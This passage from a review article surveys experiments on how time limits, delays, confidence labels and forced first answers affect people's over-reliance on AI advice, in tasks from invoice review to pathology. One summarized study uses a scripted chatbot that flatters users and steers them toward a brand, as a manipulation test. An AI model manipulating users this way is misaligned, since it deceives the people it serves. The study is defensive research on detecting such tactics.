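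The proof rests almost entirely on the assumption that extra time never hurts low-confidence decisions and never helps high-confidence ones. Moving a second from a high-confidence case to a low-confidence one therefore can't make either decision worse, so the company should keep moving seconds until the high-confidence cases are down to the minimum time. By the same reasoning, the plan does at least as well as giving every case equal time or assigning the long and short times at random.

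Giving a reviewer more time can make her less accurate. A reviewer with no time can only accept what the AI recommends, so she is as accurate as the AI. With more time, she relies more on her own judgment, which makes her more accurate on cases where she is better than the AI and less accurate on cases where she is worse. So if people outperform the AI when its confidence is low and the AI outperforms people when its confidence is high, more time helps on low-confidence cases and hurts on high-confidence ones.

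Neither half of this assumption is certain. When there are only two possible answers, the one an AI recommends has a probability of at least 50 percent by the AI's own estimate. If those estimates are accurate, its advice is right at least half the time, even in the low-confidence group. A reviewer who becomes equally more likely to reject right and wrong advice therefore won't be more accurate in that group, and will usually be less accurate. The other half of the assumption fails if the AI makes confident mistakes that a careful reviewer would catch.

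### Extra time for doubtful cases, with and without a label

The second experiment tested the plan on 479 workers, using the same kind of task. To give the workers something to contribute, the researchers trained a weaker model on seven facts about each student and showed the workers three more, including weekly study hours. Half of the 40 test cases were high-confidence, meaning the model gave its answer a probability of at least 75 percent.

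The setup favored the plan. The model was right on about 60 percent of all cases and 70 percent of the high-confidence ones, which leaves about 50 percent for the low-confidence ones. A yes-or-no system with accurate probabilities is right at least half the time, so the low-confidence group had about as many mistakes to catch as one could reasonably expect. People working without advice correctly answered 61.8 percent of the cases the model got wrong with low confidence, compared with 29.8 percent of those it got wrong with high confidence.

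The researchers randomly assigned the workers to five groups. One group worked without advice, and the other four saw the model's prediction and had different amounts of time.

| Group | Seconds per case | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy when the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Equal time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
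| Adaptive time | 25 if the AI had low confidence, 10 if high | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Adaptive time with a label | As above, with "low" or "high" confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Overall accuracy was almost the same in every group. People who saw advice and the confidence label, and whose time was divided according to the best plan, did no better than people who saw no advice.

The last column shows how much wrong advice lowered accuracy. Workers in the adaptive group and those who worked alone both had 25 seconds for these cases, but the adaptive group was right 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 61.8 percent for those who worked alone. Since the time was equal, the difference of 24 points must come from seeing the AI's answer. It may not be anchoring, though, because these workers too believed that the model was 85 percent accurate.

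Workers in the adaptive group had 7.5 more seconds for each doubtful case than workers in the equal-time group, and their accuracy on the AI's low-confidence mistakes was 1.1 points higher. At the first experiment's rate of about one point per second, the gain would have been about 7.5 points. The most likely reason for the shortfall is that these were the model's own mistakes instead of planted ones, but the first estimate was also so imprecise that it may have been too high.

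Adding the label to adaptive time raised accuracy on these cases from 37.5 to 43.8 percent, and the labeled group did significantly better than the other three groups with advice. But no group saw the label while having equal time for every case, so Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the label's effect from that of adaptive time. Adaptive time on its own achieved almost nothing, so I would not attribute much of the gain to it.

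A label also differs from a delay because it shows the reviewer which recommendation deserves less weight than the others, and she can use that information in 10 seconds as well as in 25. A worker who had heard that the model was 85 percent accurate had good reason to rely on it less when the screen showed "low".

The labeled group's 7.4-point advantage over the equal-time group on these cases amounts to roughly 0.7 of a correct decision per worker, since about ten of the 40 cases were low-confidence mistakes. Its overall accuracy was only 0.4 points higher, or less than 0.2 of a decision, so it must have lost most of that gain on other cases. Collins sees the same pattern throughout the experiment. Whenever a group followed wrong advice less often, it also followed right advice less often.

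### Why adaptive time may have bred distrust

The adaptive group without the label had only 10 seconds to consider high-confidence advice and accepted 84 percent of it. The equal-time group accepted 88.1 percent and the random-time group 87.9 percent, although both had 17.5 seconds on average. This was unexpected after the first experiment, because if short times increase agreement, the adaptive group should have accepted nearly all of the high-confidence advice.

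Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the schedule made the AI look worse than it was. Cases came in blocks of five with the same time limit. In a 25-second block, the model did little better than chance on all five cases, and workers had time to see that its answers fitted the facts badly. On cases where the model was more reliable, they had only 10 seconds to notice that. The random-time group also switched between 10 and 25 seconds but showed no such drop, so switching alone can't explain it.

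With the label, workers could see that the long blocks contained the model's low-confidence recommendations, so they had less reason to distrust its other advice because of those cases. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results and did not measure trust.

An invoice reviewer could draw the same mistaken conclusion. If the screen holds her for a minute only on the software's worst guesses, those are the cases she will remember. A company that adopts the plan should at least tell reviewers why some cases get longer. It should also expect their trust to change over time. Proposition 1 leaves this out because it assumes that each case has no effect on the next.

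### Putting people under time pressure

If extra time makes people less likely to follow wrong advice, time pressure should make them more likely to follow it. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, using logic puzzles in which participants chose a medicine for a sick alien. The screen showed all the information they needed, which was a list of symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. Each alien had a best medicine and a second-best one, which was also correct but earned only half a point. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, the second-best 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent.

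Some participants worked against two clocks, one for the whole session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. The second clock put pressure on them by turning red at zero and then counting into negative numbers, but nobody had to stop.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute periods with and without the clocks. Over-reliance in AI-first review was 0.51 without them and 0.56 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the researchers noticed that people who had worked against the clocks stayed fast after the clocks disappeared, so comparing the two kinds of period understated the effect of pressure. This also matters for attempts to slow reviewers down, because people who have learned to rush may keep rushing when they no longer have to.

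For the second experiment, they assigned 316 people to work either with the clocks or without them for the full 20 minutes.

| | Seconds per puzzle, without → with clocks | Over-reliance | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 86 → 44 | | 0.66 → 0.51 |
| AI-first | 76 → 41 | 0.41 → 0.59 | 0.77 → 0.74 |
| AI-second | 79 → 55 | 0.36 → 0.44 | 0.79 → 0.76 |

In AI-first review, hurried participants accepted 59 percent of the AI's poor recommendations, while those without the clocks accepted 41 percent. This increase is statistically significant and close to the 19-point difference in the first Rastogi experiment. It comes from a larger sample, and Swaroop and colleagues had predicted it.

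Yet scores barely fell, partly because half of the poor recommendations were second-best medicines, which still earned half a point. More importantly, hurried people did much worse on their own. Without advice, time pressure cut the average score from 0.66 to 0.51, well below the AI's 0.70. A hurried person loses fewer points by copying the AI, including some of its mistakes, than by working alone, so she may have been right to rely on it more.

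Over-reliance was similar in AI-first and AI-second review without time pressure, but under time pressure it was 0.59 in AI-first review and 0.44 in AI-second review. An unbiased reviewer should reach the same decision in either order, so this gap is some evidence that the AI's answer influenced hurried reviewers more than the information in it justified. However, the AI-second group also got another 20 recommended seconds to reconsider and spent longer on each puzzle, which may explain part of the gap.

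Participants also differed a great deal, and those who accepted many poor recommendations in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half. In an exploratory analysis of the hurried participants, those who over-relied most got 70 percent of hard puzzles right when they had to answer before seeing the advice, compared with 55 percent when they didn't. Answering first made the others slower but no more accurate. This suggests that a company could also divide its time budget by reviewer instead of by case, slowing down only the people who have accepted wrong advice before. It would need cases with known answers to identify them.

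### Pathologists against a ten-second countdown

Puzzles about aliens don't draw on professional knowledge. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists and most with over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumor cells in an image of tissue. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample has too few tumor cells.

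The participants first judged 20 images on their own. Two weeks later they judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. All the estimates, including the wrong ones, came from a working AI system, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial mistakes on the others.

The researchers counted clear cases of harm using a threshold of 25 percent, which one common genetic test requires. A case counted if the participant's answer was on the correct side of the threshold when working alone, the AI's answer was on the wrong side, and the participant's answer with the AI's help was also on the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 decisions without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it, so time pressure had no effect on how often people gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

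These 38 decisions are about 7 percent of the total, which includes images on which the AI was right and images that the participant had already misjudged. No such reversal was possible on those images, so the rate at which people followed wrong advice must be higher among the remaining decisions.

The reversals did seem worse under time pressure. The final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as greater severity. But each average comes from 19 decisions that varied widely, and the gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could well be due to chance.

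The countdown's clearest effect was to increase reliance on the AI in general. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase. In a regression that predicted the final estimate from the participant's own first estimate and the AI's, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown, and the weight on the participant's own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, reports nearly identical reliance figures, 0.49 and 0.55, and also covers 560 decisions split evenly by time pressure. It probably uses the same data, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

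An increase of 0.06 is modest. Participants one experience bracket apart, such as 5 to 10 years and 10 to 15 years, differed by about as much, with the more experienced relying less.

Some of the measured reliance may not be reliance. The scale measures how far the final estimate is from the first one, in either direction. If a pathologist first says 30 percent, sees the AI's 50 and then says 20, she has moved away from the advice but still scores 0.25. People rarely give the same estimate when asked again two weeks later, and hurried estimates are probably more erratic, which would raise the score even if nobody paid more attention to the AI. The regression does account for direction, so the finding doesn't depend on the scale alone. A group that judged the images twice without any AI would have shown how much people's estimates change anyway.

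Relying more on the AI under time pressure may also have been reasonable. Working alone, participants were off by 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI's help, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2. They also gave far more weight to the AI's estimate when it was better than their own (0.74) than when it was worse (0.30), so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. The researchers did not split these weights by time pressure, so it is unknown whether the countdown weakened that ability.

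### Time to look and time to decide

These experiments all change the total time for a case. In AI-second review, a company can give extra time either before the reviewer's first answer or after the advice appears. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied these two periods separately in a spatial reasoning task and a counting task.

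Giving participants more time after they saw the advice made them more likely to follow it. The effect of giving them more time before their first answer depended on the task. Participants also tended to keep their first answers.

The first result fits the idea that people adjust slowly from wherever they start, though it seems to contradict the claim that time weakens the pull of AI advice. Extra time can move reviewers away from the AI's answer in AI-first review, where they start from it, and toward it in AI-second review, where they start from their own. Cao and colleagues were not testing this explanation, and people may simply need time to see why the AI is right. Either way, a minimum time on the final screen could have opposite effects under the two review orders, so a company that wants reviewers to agree less with the AI can't count on a longer wait to achieve that.

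Extra time also helps people less when they have had AI help from the start. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), Jiayin Zhi and colleagues at the University of Chicago gave participants 10 or 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay from a set of documents. Participants could use a chatbot throughout, only in the first third of their time, only in the last third, or not at all. Those who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays when they had 10 minutes, but those who started without it tended to do better when they had 30.

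The extra 20 minutes greatly improved the essays of people who began on their own and only modestly improved the others. According to Fu's account of the experiment, people who had the chatbot from the start added very few arguments of their own when they had more time, and they went back to the documents less after they began writing. Writing an essay is very different from approving an invoice, but these people had three times as long and did not use the time to think beyond what the AI had given them.

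### Wrong advice or all advice

Time pressure seems to increase reliance on AI advice when the advice comes first, but the increase probably applies to right advice as well as wrong. Swaroop and colleagues reported only responses to poor recommendations. Under time pressure, the pathology experts gave the AI more weight in general but reversed correct answers no more often. In the second Rastogi experiment, which allowed a comparison, reliance on right and wrong advice rose and fell together.

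Older work on automated aids supports the same conclusion. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes experiments by Rice and Keller (2009) in which people had help from a highly reliable aid. When people had enough time, they tended to ignore the aid's recommendations and did worse than the aid alone would have. Under time pressure, they tended to comply and did as well as the aid or better.

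Pressure from a queue has a similar effect to a countdown and is closer to what reviewers face at work. In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) gave participants an algorithm's advice as they served arriving customers. Participants were more willing to use the advice when customers arrived faster and when the algorithm was better. Those with both a heavy load and the better algorithm accepted its advice by default in later periods and worked especially quickly.

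Rosbach and colleagues cite some exceptions. In one experiment on consumers' price judgments, time pressure had no significant effect on anchoring. They also cite Rieger and Manzey as having found less reliance on automation when time was short. In Rieger and Manzey's paper, *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, time pressure never improved overall performance, and an aid reduced the harm only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. So the benefit that Rice and Keller saw from hurrying people does not always occur.

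If time pressure mostly makes people accept more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong, removing that pressure will mostly make them accept less of both. The effect on their decisions then depends on how often the AI is right. Workers in the first Rastogi experiment saw wrong advice in 15 of 36 cases, so rejecting more advice was likely to improve their decisions. Rice and Keller's participants used their extra time to overrule an aid that was highly reliable.

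## Experiments that hold the advice back or make accepting it harder

A company could change when a reviewer sees the AI's advice, or what she must do to get it, instead of changing how much time she has. Two experiments, published in 2019 and 2021, made this idea popular.

### Waiting for a slow algorithm

In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (2019), Park and colleagues had people do simple visual recognition tasks with advice from an algorithm. Different groups received the advice at different speeds. Park's master's thesis on this work, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (2020), reports that people who had to wait longer followed good algorithms more and bad algorithms somewhat less.

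A company would want this pattern, because a delay that only made people suspicious would also have lowered their use of good algorithms. However, the improvement was weaker for bad algorithms, which are the ones that matter for over-reliance. In interviews after the in-person sessions, participants said they had often used the wait to think about the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

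A short wait suits visual tasks well because the picture contains everything a person needs to form an independent estimate. It helps much less when an invoice reviewer would have to call the supplier to settle a doubt.

### Three ways to make people think first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared a wait with two other forms of cognitive forcing. On Mechanical Turk, 199 people looked at pictures of meals. They chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75 percent of the time. The rest of the time, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrates, a mistake a careful person could notice.

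The three forcing designs all showed the same advice and explanation, but not immediately:

- In the wait design, a message announced for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the advice appeared.
- In the on-request design, people saw the advice only if they clicked a button.
- In the first-answer design, which other researchers have since tried with physicians, people made a decision, saw the advice and could then change their minds.

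For comparison, some people saw the advice and explanation at once, and one version added a note when the AI was unsure. Others had no AI. Each participant used two of the designs in turn, with 12 scored meals in each, and the AI was wrong about three of the 12.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
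| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Whole swap correct, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole swap correct, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing cut the share of people who removed the ingredient the AI suggested from 64 to 48 percent, which is the result people usually cite. But people working without the AI found the right ingredient in 49 percent of these meals, while people in the forcing designs found it in 27 percent and people who saw the advice at once found it in 8 percent. Seeing the wrong advice at once therefore lowered accuracy by 41 points, and forcing recovered 19 of them.

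Forcing made no significant difference to accuracy over all the meals. The AI was wrong on about a quarter of them, and the averages in the table imply that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from roughly 72 to 67 percent. When an AI is right 75 percent of the time, a loss of about 6 points on right advice cancels a gain of 19 points on wrong advice, so a loss of 5 points cancels most of that gain. Both groups were also much less accurate than the AI would have been alone.

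Forcing also reduced over-reliance only in the choice of what to remove. For the whole swap, people followed the AI's wrong suggestion 26 percent of the time with forcing and 30 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The experiment also doesn't show that waiting works. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three forcing designs for the main comparison and found no significant differences among them, but with only about 44 people using each design, they could have missed a considerable difference. The 16-point reduction is for the three designs combined and shouldn't be credited to the 30-second timer alone.

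### Who disliked the forcing designs

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people liked the most effective designs least. Participants who did best when the AI was wrong tended to trust the system less and want to use it less. The researchers see a trade-off, since a company may struggle to introduce a tool its reviewers dislike.

The direct comparison gives weaker support to this conclusion. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without it, and willingness to use the system often averaged 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without it. Neither difference was significant. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64) but no more difficult to work with. The correlation may also have another cause, since someone who has just caught the AI making several mistakes has good reason to trust it less, whether or not the design annoyed them.

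Need for cognition, or the enjoyment of effortful thinking, made a difference to both results. The researchers divided the participants at the median score.

| | High need for cognition, at once → forcing | Low need for cognition, at once → forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Whole swap correct, AI wrong | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |
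| Trust, out of 5 | 3.89 → 3.56 | 3.93 → 3.93 |
| Willingness to use often, out of 5 | 3.75 → 3.44 | 3.73 → 3.86 |

Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think. Only these people improved significantly at the whole ingredient swap, but they and the people who like thinking less both improved significantly, and by similar amounts, at finding the right ingredient. The researchers tested each group separately, and a significant result in only one group does not establish that the groups differ.

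Surprisingly, people who enjoy thinking said they trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than immediate advice, while the others did not mind them. Perhaps people who would have thought about the meal anyway resented the obstacle. If so, a company's most conscientious reviewers might resist these designs the most.

### Three things a delay might do

Making a reviewer wait for the AI's advice could change her decision in several ways. She may use the time to study the case. She may form her own answer, which then competes with the AI's as an anchor. Or she may take the wait as a sign that the system is unsure or working hard.

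Time with the case can help the reviewer tell good advice from bad. If she takes the wait as a sign of doubt, she discounts the advice, and if she takes it as a sign of effort, she trusts it more, whether or not the advice is right. Forming her own answer helps only if that answer is fairly accurate, since she may cling to it when the AI is right.

Researchers can separate these influences by comparing designs that differ in only one of them.

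| Design | Chance to study the case first | Must record an answer | Wait seems to come from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait while the AI "processes" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wait that the company openly imposes | Yes | No | No |
| Advice on request | Yes | No | No |
| Required first answer, no timer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wait with the case hidden | No | No | Yes |

For example, if a reviewer behaves differently when the screen attributes a 30-second wait to the AI than when it attributes the same wait to company policy, she is responding to what she thinks the wait implies about the AI. If a wait helps even when the case is hidden, the benefit can't come from studying the case during that time.

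Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs: making people wait while a processing message was shown, showing the advice only on request, and requiring people to answer before seeing the advice. The last two don't make the AI seem slow, yet they did about as well as the wait. This hints that the benefit came from the chance to study the meal first, although the groups were too small to confirm it.

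Park's result is better evidence that a delay can do more than send a signal, because the delay made people use good algorithms more and bad ones less. If people had simply taken slowness as a sign of doubt, they would have followed both less, and if they had taken it as a sign of effort, they would have followed both more. They must instead have been comparing the advice with something, most likely their own judgment of the picture.

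### What people read into a slow answer

The speed of a prediction can still affect how much people rely on it. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven studies with 1,928 people. Participants judged slow predictions from algorithms to be less accurate than fast ones, and were less willing to rely on them. The effect was the opposite for human predictions. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people see slowness as a sign of effort in both cases, but expect prediction to be easy for an algorithm, so its extra effort doesn't make them trust it more.

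Tests of a forced delay can give misleading results if the screen presents the delay as processing time. People may reject more wrong advice simply because the AI looks slow. They would then reject more correct advice too, without having thought harder about the case.

With chatbots, by contrast, a delay can make replies seem better. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people do writing and advice tasks, such as inventing a slogan or assessing a job offer, with help from GPT-4o. The first word of each reply appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and the rest followed at a fixed speed. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the replies as less thoughtful after 2 seconds (5.76) than after 9 (6.09) or 20 (6.11). Participants also found the replies more useful after 9 seconds than after 2.

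The delay did not significantly affect how much people trusted the replies, how many requests they made or how often they copied the text. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 described it as the AI thinking or processing. Only five, all with the 9-second delay, mentioned using the time, for instance to reread the instructions or plan the next question.

In Park's interviews, by contrast, people often described thinking during the wait. Some of Tan's participants may have done so without mentioning it, since the question was open-ended. The tasks also differed, because Park's participants had a picture to judge and could begin at once, whereas Tan's had handed the work of writing slogans to a chatbot and had little to do until the slogans arrived. A reviewer with an invoice in front of her is more like Park's participants, unless she has grown used to letting the software read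 the paperwork.

Tan and colleagues' experiment shows that a delay can improve people's impression of an AI without changing what it writes. This side effect is unwelcome for a company that wants its reviewers to be more critical. They did not plant wrong answers, so the experiment can't show whether the apparent thoughtfulness made people accept more mistakes.

In conversation, people seem to think less of a system that replies slowly. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 54 people talked with animated characters that took different amounts of time to reply. The characters seemed less competent the longer they took. Afterwards, 31 participants said they preferred characters that replied in 1.5 seconds, and 33 said they disliked those that took 6.5 seconds. People presumably expect quick replies in conversation and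 are more patient when they ask for a piece of writing.

The largest body of evidence comes from *Worth the Wait* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which studied ordinary use of compar:IA, a French Ministry of Culture website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Traffic at the companies that run the models slowed some answers for reasons unrelated to their content. In 324,029 conversations, slower answers earned no detectable advantage in the votes, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. But visitors who had waited longer were less likely to ask a second question.

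The way an answer appeared mattered far more than how long it took. When a visitor's question matched an earlier one, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared on the screen as the model wrote it, or showed a stored answer all at once. Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that visitors had seen in both forms. These texts won 57 percent of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29 percent when they appeared all at once. Voters called the instant version less complete, and more often superficial or incorrect, although the wording was identical.

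The voters chose between two answers and did not have to catch an error before approving anything. Still, a 28-point difference for identical text suggests that presentation can strongly influence how sound an AI's output seems. Software that displays the AI's reasoning word by word while a reviewer waits may slow her down but also make the AI's verdict more convincing. A blank screen, or a message that the wait is a company rule, would probably avoid making the verdict more convincing.

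### Advice on request, or only after a disagreement

A company could let reviewers ask for advice when they want it instead of using a timer. Kokje, Lermer and Gaube presented two such experiments in *AI-augmented decision-making in one-to-one face matching* at TeaP 2025, a conference of experimental psychologists. Participants decided whether two faces belonged to the same person, as a border officer does with a passport photograph.

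In the first experiment, people did about equally well whether they had to request the AI's advice or saw it by default. They tended to agree with the AI more when they had requested its advice, and to disagree more when they had requested an explanation. The requests may not have caused these patterns. People probably ask for advice when they are unsure, and are then inclined to take it, while those who ask for an explanation may already doubt the answer.

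In the second experiment, people answered first and saw the AI's recommendation only if it differed from their own answer. They agreed with the AI less often and were more confident when they rejected wrong advice. They also made better decisions than the AI would have made alone, which Kokje and colleagues had not seen with their other designs. Neither the meal experiment nor the second Rastogi experiment showed this complementarity.

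In a yes-or-no task, hiding advice that agrees with the reviewer does little harm. Seeing it would not have changed her answer, though it might have made her more confident in a mistake she shared with the AI. She sees a recommendation only when it contradicts her answer, so either she or the AI must be wrong, and she has good reason to look again. But the method saves a company little work, because she must judge every case herself before the software can help her.

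### Forcing designs that did not help

Other tests of cognitive forcing have been less encouraging. *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition* (Vejandla et al., 2026) tested three forcing designs on 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. According to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026), none of the designs reduced the bias that the AI's recommendations caused, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

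One plausible reason is that reviewers in such cases have less evidence to check the advice against. A person who looks again at a picture of a meal can find the right answer in it, but nothing in a patient's file settles whether he will become violent. If an AI overstates the risk for some group of patients, each recommendation may look reasonable by itself. A reviewer would have to compare many cases to notice the pattern, and pausing on each one doesn't give her that comparison.

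Poonsiriwong and colleagues also ran their own test, with 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip and to research a work presentation. The chatbot followed a script that included manipulative tactics, such as flattering the user or favoring a brand. A separate program monitored the conversation. It warned some participants whenever it detected such a tactic, and explained the tactics to others beforehand. Each approach had one version that only invited people to reflect and one that required a response.

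Without a warning, people followed 71.7 percent of the recommendations the chatbot steered them toward. A warning at the right moment reduced this to 53.7 percent. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0 percent, which was not significantly different from either of the other figures. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that writing a response did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

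The explanations given beforehand did not significantly reduce the figure either, whether or not a response was required. A timely warning, like the confidence label in the second Rastogi experiment, indicates which advice to doubt. Requiring a response to every warning adds work but no further information, and it may interrupt people while they are trying to follow the conversation.

What people think about during a pause probably matters more than the pause. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with a chatbot that listed its planned steps before presenting a draft. The 214 participants used it to help with tasks such as summarizing a long set of product reviews. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered how the result would change if the AI altered a key step, and a third did both. A fourth group went straight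 to the draft.

The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental effort. Combining the two exercises seemed to bring no added benefit and may even have been counterproductive. If extra time or effort were enough, the group that did both exercises should have had an advantage. The result fits Chapman and Johnson's earlier finding that a reason against the anchor removed its influence, while a reason in its favor did not. Someone who looks for hidden assumptions is looking for ways the plan could be wrong, but someone who imagines a different step may take the rest of the plan for granted.

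(Ghosh and colleagues describe the meal experiment as having required people to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. None of its three designs asked for this, so the better precedent for their own result is the research on anchoring.)

Participants thought the exercise about altering a step was more helpful, but it was less effective. A company that chose a design by asking its reviewers would therefore have picked the worse exercise. Ratings in the meal experiment were also a poor guide to how well people caught the AI's mistakes.

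### When rejecting the advice takes more work

All these designs hold the advice back or make it harder to accept, whereas many workplaces make it harder to reject. An expert can accept a flag by clicking "confirm", but to reject it she has to write an explanation or enter the correct figure. The extra work may discourage her from disagreeing, even when she has noticed a mistake.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, together with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from the table, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so that they could control the errors. They varied three things at random:

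- Half of the workers had to enter the correct value whenever they called a figure wrong, and the others only had to mark it as wrong.
- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the workers could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10 percent.

Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, which were the same for everyone. Four of the suggestions were wrong and three were right.

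Workers who had to supply a correction rejected fewer of the AI's suggestions. They missed more of its errors, so the extra work increased over-reliance, but they also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent compared with 66 percent, or one more correct table for every seven workers. This difference was statistically significant in the simple comparison, but there was no difference in accuracy in a regression that also accounted for the workers' characteristics and the time they took.

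The higher accuracy is surprising because most of the scored suggestions were wrong, so accepting more of them should lower accuracy. With four wrong suggestions and three right ones, accuracy can rise only if the rate of wrongful rejections falls by more than four thirds of the percentage-point increase in missed errors. The requirement to enter a better figure must therefore have prevented many mistaken rejections. Perhaps some people went back to the table, failed to find a better figure and realized that the AI had been right. Others may have accepted suggestions just to avoid the extra work.

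Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on the purpose of the review. If the AI is usually right and a company counts all errors equally, making rejection harder may help, because reviewers will overrule fewer good recommendations. But a company that employs reviewers to catch rare, serious errors will catch fewer of them. It could make accepting and rejecting take similar effort by asking for a short reason with either decision. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that nobody can save effort by agreeing.

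The quality of the first three suggestions had no meaningful effect on how people handled the rest. This is somewhat surprising because Rastogi and colleagues had attributed the distrust in their adaptive group to errors its members had time to notice. But Beck's workers did not learn which of their answers were right, so some may not have realized that the AI had begun with three mistakes.

The bonus made no meaningful difference either. Penalties for errors did help in the bus experiments by Lieder and colleagues, but this result gives less reason to expect that accountability could replace a timer. However, a small prize that only one in ten workers would win is a weak form of accountability.

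Workers' attitudes mattered more than any of the three variations. About 1,230 workers had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with unfavorable views of the technology rejected more suggestions, including more correct ones, but were more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors. Distrust was likely to help because four of the seven suggestions were wrong. If the system were right 95 percent of the time, these workers might well do worse than more trusting ones.

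Beck and colleagues also recorded how long people took, and correct and incorrect answers both averaged 55 seconds. Total time was almost uncorrelated with accuracy. After adjusting for other differences, they found that slower workers were somewhat more accurate and missed fewer errors, but also rejected more correct figures. Since the workers chose their own pace, this doesn't show what imposing a minimum time would do. But it matches the experiments with fixed seconds per case, in which changing the time tended to affect reliance on right and wrong advice together.

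The kind of error made a much larger difference. Workers caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When they had to understand the reporting rules to see that a figure was wrong, they caught only 31 percent. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who did not know that companies can calculate emissions from purchased electricity in two ways, and only 21 percent of workers judged it correctly. For cases like these, a company would do better to train its reviewers or consult a specialist than to make reviewers wait.

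## Trials with physicians, analysts and other professionals

The workers in Beck's study missed most of the errors that only someone familiar with the reporting rules could see. Specialists know the rules of their own field, so they might resist wrong advice better than the online workers who took part in most of these experiments.

Older evidence gives some reason to doubt this. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which 50 professional readers of mammograms interpreted cases with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the tool. Six is a small sample, but the result is plausible because following the software would most reduce the accuracy of readers who are better than it on hard cases.

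### Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI

If early advice distorts expert judgment, specialists should do better when they answer before seeing it. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared the two review orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, who had a median of nine years' experience. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, making 1,320 yes-or-no decisions in total. Eleven worked in AI-first review and eight in AI-second review.

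The radiologists' final decisions matched the AI's 91 percent of the time in AI-first review and 89 percent in AI-second review. The gap looks small partly because most findings were absent and the form defaulted to "no". When the AI flagged a finding as present, they agreed 71 percent of the time in AI-first review and 65 percent in AI-second review. Both differences were statistically significant by the fairly lenient standard the researchers chose.

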